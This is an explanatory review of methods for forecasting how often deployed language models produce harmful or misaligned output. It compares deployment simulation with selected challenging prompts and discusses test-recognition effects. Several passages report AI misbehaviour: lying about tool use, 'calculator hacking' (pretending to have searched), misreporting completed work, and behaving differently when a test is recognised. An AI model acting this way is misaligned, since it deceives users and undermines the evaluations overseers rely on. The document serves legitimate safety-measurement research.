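Researchers who study rare prompts have to define the distribution the prompts come from. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) generates prompts from an artificial distribution and estimates how often they trigger extremely long or repetitive output. It emphasizes that its results are controlled comparisons, not estimates of how common such output is in deployment. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026)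 studies small models and events caused by between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion inputs. Some existing methods estimated the probability of the rarest events as zero because they found no input that caused them. Which method did best depended on how serious each kind of error was, and one that tended to overestimate was preferable when missing a real risk was much worse than raising a false alarm.

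To estimate a population rate, it is usually better to have experts label responses to new prompts than repeated responses to the same ones. Suppose the model always answers some harmful prompts and always refuses the rest. Reviewing ten responses to each of 200 prompts would then provide no more information than reviewing one response to each, and the standard error would be about 3.2 times as large as with 2,000 different prompts. Repeated responses are worth labeling when the claim is about someone who will submit the same prompt repeatedly.

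## Checking estimates against behaviour in deployment

Any estimate of a population rate depends on assumptions about which prompts people will send and how the model will respond. A developer that logs its traffic can test those assumptions by predicting a rate before releasing a model and measuring it afterwards. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI for the GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They also made predictions from prompts that OpenAI had collected because earlier models mishandled them, so the study directly tests how selecting prompts by outcome affects the estimates.

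### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Deployment simulation starts from conversations between users and a model already in use. Williams and colleagues draw user messages uniformly at random, keep each conversation up to that message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Graders with fixed instructions then label each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour. After release, the same graders label the new model's replies to real users.

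The share of replies flagged when a model answers prompts from another model's traffic serves as a forecast of the share that will be flagged once the model is in use. This method doesn't require labelling the prompts, so harm labels can't distort the sample. The result corresponds to harmful completions per 100,000 prompts, not to the harmful compliance rate.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 categories, from harassment to lying about tool use. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the production rates, although they had improved the simulation after the model's release. Their forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

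### Prompts chosen because earlier models failed

OpenAI's Challenging Prompts are real production prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave. Selecting prompts this way produces failure rates far above those in ordinary traffic, and it can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose the developer reruns the same model on the 910 prompts in the worked population that led to harmful completions. If repeated answers are independent within each stratum, the compliance rate would be 59%, as it was for prompts that another model had answered. The unchanged model would seem to have fixed two fifths of its failures because of regression to the mean. The set would also miss any prompt that the old model refused but a new one answers.

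To turn failure rates on Challenging Prompts into forecasts for traffic, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category:

log q = α log x + β

Here *x* is a model's failure rate on the Challenging Prompts and *q* is its failure rate in production. The line was fitted to three earlier models and then applied to GPT-5.4. Three points are few for estimating a line's two parameters, so a developer with data on more past models might get better forecasts from the same prompts.

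The table gives GPT-5.4's results. All columns except the first column of figures are rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Forecast from Challenging Prompts | Forecast from simulation | GPT-5.2's rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 53.9 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 47.6 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 18.6 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
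| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 23.7 | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 6.6 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.7 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |

Simulation gave a better forecast than OpenAI's Challenging Prompts in six of the nine categories. The Challenging Prompts were most clearly misleading for non-violent wrongdoing, which covers help with illegal conduct. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, failures in this category fell from 7.7% to zero on the selected prompts but fell only slightly in traffic. The selected prompts also give a poor idea of which problems are common. GPT-5.4 failed on them more often for violence than for sexual content, but in traffic, failures involving sexual content were eight times as frequent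 as those involving violence.

A test of the average forecasting error favoured simulation (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmatory, because they corrected a mistake in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the actual rates. The forecasts they registered before release gave p = 0.13, and the improved forecasts gave p = 0.006 before the correction.

Another test was whether each method predicted the direction of change. Across three releases, a category's production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Simulation was right in all five cases where the methods differed, but three of those were for extremism, where no model had failed on any Challenging Prompt, so that method predicted no change. Without extremism, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases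 and Challenging Prompts in 7. On the 14 smaller changes, simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times.

According to the published rates, simulation predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10 (83%). This figure is more useful than the 92% for judging a particular forecast, because a developer can't know before release which changes will turn out to be large.

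### Is simulation better than assuming no change?

A much simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. Simulation was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories and had no overall advantage (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Many of GPT-5.4's rates were similar to GPT-5.2's, so a forecast of no change was hard to improve on.

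Two common behaviours had large and opposite effects on the overall result. The rate of lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000, close to the simulation's forecast of 198. For fabricated facts, the forecast was 127 per 100,000, less than half of GPT-5.2's rate of 268, but the actual rate was 322.

Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of category and release. Much of this correlation arises because some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the correlations calculated from the published rates are about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that a forecasting method can detect changes between releases.

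A forecast that assumes no change can never predict a new kind of misbehaviour. In the period studied, the researchers knew of one important new kind in ChatGPT, "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. Their audit of simulated replies would have found it before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one behaviour, which was fairly common and which they already knew about.

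### Separating the prompt mix from the replay environment

Simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was also for calculator hacking. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic. This splits the error into two factors:

forecast / actual = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

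The first factor compares the same model on old and new prompts, so it measures the effect of the changing prompt mix. The second compares replayed replies with real ones on the same model's traffic, so it measures how closely the replay matches real conditions, including the tools. The two can cancel out, in which case the forecast is right by luck.

The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the replay software and the production system, which they have since fixed. Reweighting prompts corrects only the error that comes from the choice of prompts, so an evaluator with exactly the right prompts could still be far off.

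This formula omits a third source of error, mistakes by the graders. The forecast and the "actual" rate come from the same graders, so a close match can't show that the graders are right. If a grader wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless replies, it would add about 10 per 100,000 to both figures, nearly the whole measured rate for non-violent wrongdoing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives an example. GPT-5.5 appeared to fail on 13.2% of the challenging hate prompts, but OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

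### The traffic that is left out

The study's sample is random only within a filtered part of OpenAI's traffic. It leaves out users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, employees, the coding agent Codex, API requests from other companies' software, and conversations with file attachments. None of this traffic could be selected, so weighting the sample cannot restore it.

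Comparing forecasts with production rates can't detect this bias either, because the production rates come from the same filtered traffic. People with sensitive requests might prefer a Temporary Chat. If the excluded traffic made up a fifth of the total and had five times the measured rate of harmful replies, the overall rate would be 1.8 times the measured one.

Very rare harms are also missing. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky prompts and correcting for it with weights, but this won't help if a new model's abilities lead to requests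 that nobody has made before.

The audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers take this to rule out any new kind more frequent than about 1 in 35,000. For this bound, they assume that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample, and their only evidence for this is calculator hacking.

### Public conversations as a substitute

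Outside researchers can't sample a company's private logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. These forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent production data. They were right about which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This is better than one might expect from conversations that were two to three years old and came from a service that seems to have attracted toxic requests.

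Some errors are much larger than the average. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the analysis to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. An outsider who measured 10 harmful replies per 100,000 would therefore have to allow for a production rate anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. Errors in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as misreporting completed work, were about 37 times as large as those in the other categories. WildChat contains little agent work, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages.

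Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning. For the categories that involve deception and similar misbehaviour, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

Sheahan and Carroll also ran 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of these models had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations, and the two methods ranked them almost identically (rank correlation 0.97). This is good evidence that the methods detect something in common, but it doesn't validate the WildChat *rates* for non-OpenAI models, because the researchers had production rates only for OpenAI's.

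### When a model can recognise a test

A test set with the right mix of prompts can still give the wrong rate if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose an evaluator copies the mix of harmful prompts in the worked example's population, but the test format makes the model more cautious, so it refuses 60% of the subtly harmful prompts instead of 40%. The measured harmful compliance rate would be 0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 40% = 30.5%, when the true rate is 45.5%. Weighting can't correct this, because all the test prompts share a format that real prompts don't have.

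To measure how recognisable different tests were to GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from six groups of traditional tests. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

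Recognising a test when asked is different from noticing one unprompted. GPT-5.2 stated in its reasoning that it was undergoing an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones and 26.8% of tests for scheming. The last figure comes mainly from one dataset, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts and had a rate of 43.7%. In Williams and colleagues' detailed results, 8 of the 15 scheming datasets had a rate of zero. The traditional tests were mostly coding, mathematics and alignment tests, so the detection rates may not apply to standard sets of harmful prompts such as AdvBench.

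Evidence that this awareness changes refusal rates is mixed. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found more refusals when a model's reasoning mentioned a test, but calls the link correlational. It may arise because blatantly harmful requests both look like tests and are easy to refuse. Experiments that alter a model's internal state are better evidence of cause. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites one in which changing the internal signals of test awareness also changed compliance with harmful requests. However, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the size and direction of such effects vary between models, and adding or removing explicit mentions of a test has at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

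*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open-weight models. Presenting requests as hypothetical lowered outright refusals by 5.8 percentage points. On HarmBench, 21 of 140 changes in framing had a statistically significant effect, and the largest raised compliance by 30 points. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results at the usual 5% threshold, so some of the effects are probably real, but most of the changes made no detectable difference. An evaluator therefore can't assume that test awareness always inflates safety scores, or correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

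Models can also recognise simulated deployments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks in which another model imitated the tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. When OpenAI kept only the tasks on which neither model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. This is reassuring, but awareness depends on the model, so the filter could distort the comparison. It also can't remove cases in which a model recognised the test without mentioning it.

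At least one other developer does a similar check. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares safety evaluations with deployment traffic by measuring how often the Beam model mentions being tested. The rates were similar except on jailbreak tests, where the model sometimes pointed out that the user was attempting a jailbreak. The developer thinks this may be useful, because a model that recognises an attack may resist it better.

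### What developers say about their test prompts

OpenAI now describes its test prompts more precisely than it used to. In the GPT-5 system card, it called the conversations in its Production Benchmarks "representative of production data", so a reader could easily have taken the scores as estimates of how often the model fails in ordinary use. In the later GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI described the benchmarks as representative of *challenging* examples, built around cases that existing models handled badly, and warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

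The GPT-5.5 card shows how much rates can differ between challenging and representative prompts. GPT-5.5 gave unsafe replies to 17.8% of the challenging harassment prompts. On representative prompts, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of the model's replies would potentially break the harassment policy, a rate roughly 300 times lower. The estimate is for the model without OpenAI's other safeguards, and the company cautions that such estimates sometimes have significant biases.

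In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI also acknowledges that selection affects comparisons between models. Its fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from attacker models instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI says the lower scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are expected. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, which helps show that Astra's resistance extends beyond its training examples. But if that attacker also developed its prompts against the earlier models, the set still favours Astra. The card's multiturn tests compare the models more fairly because the attackers adjust their strategy to each model's responses.
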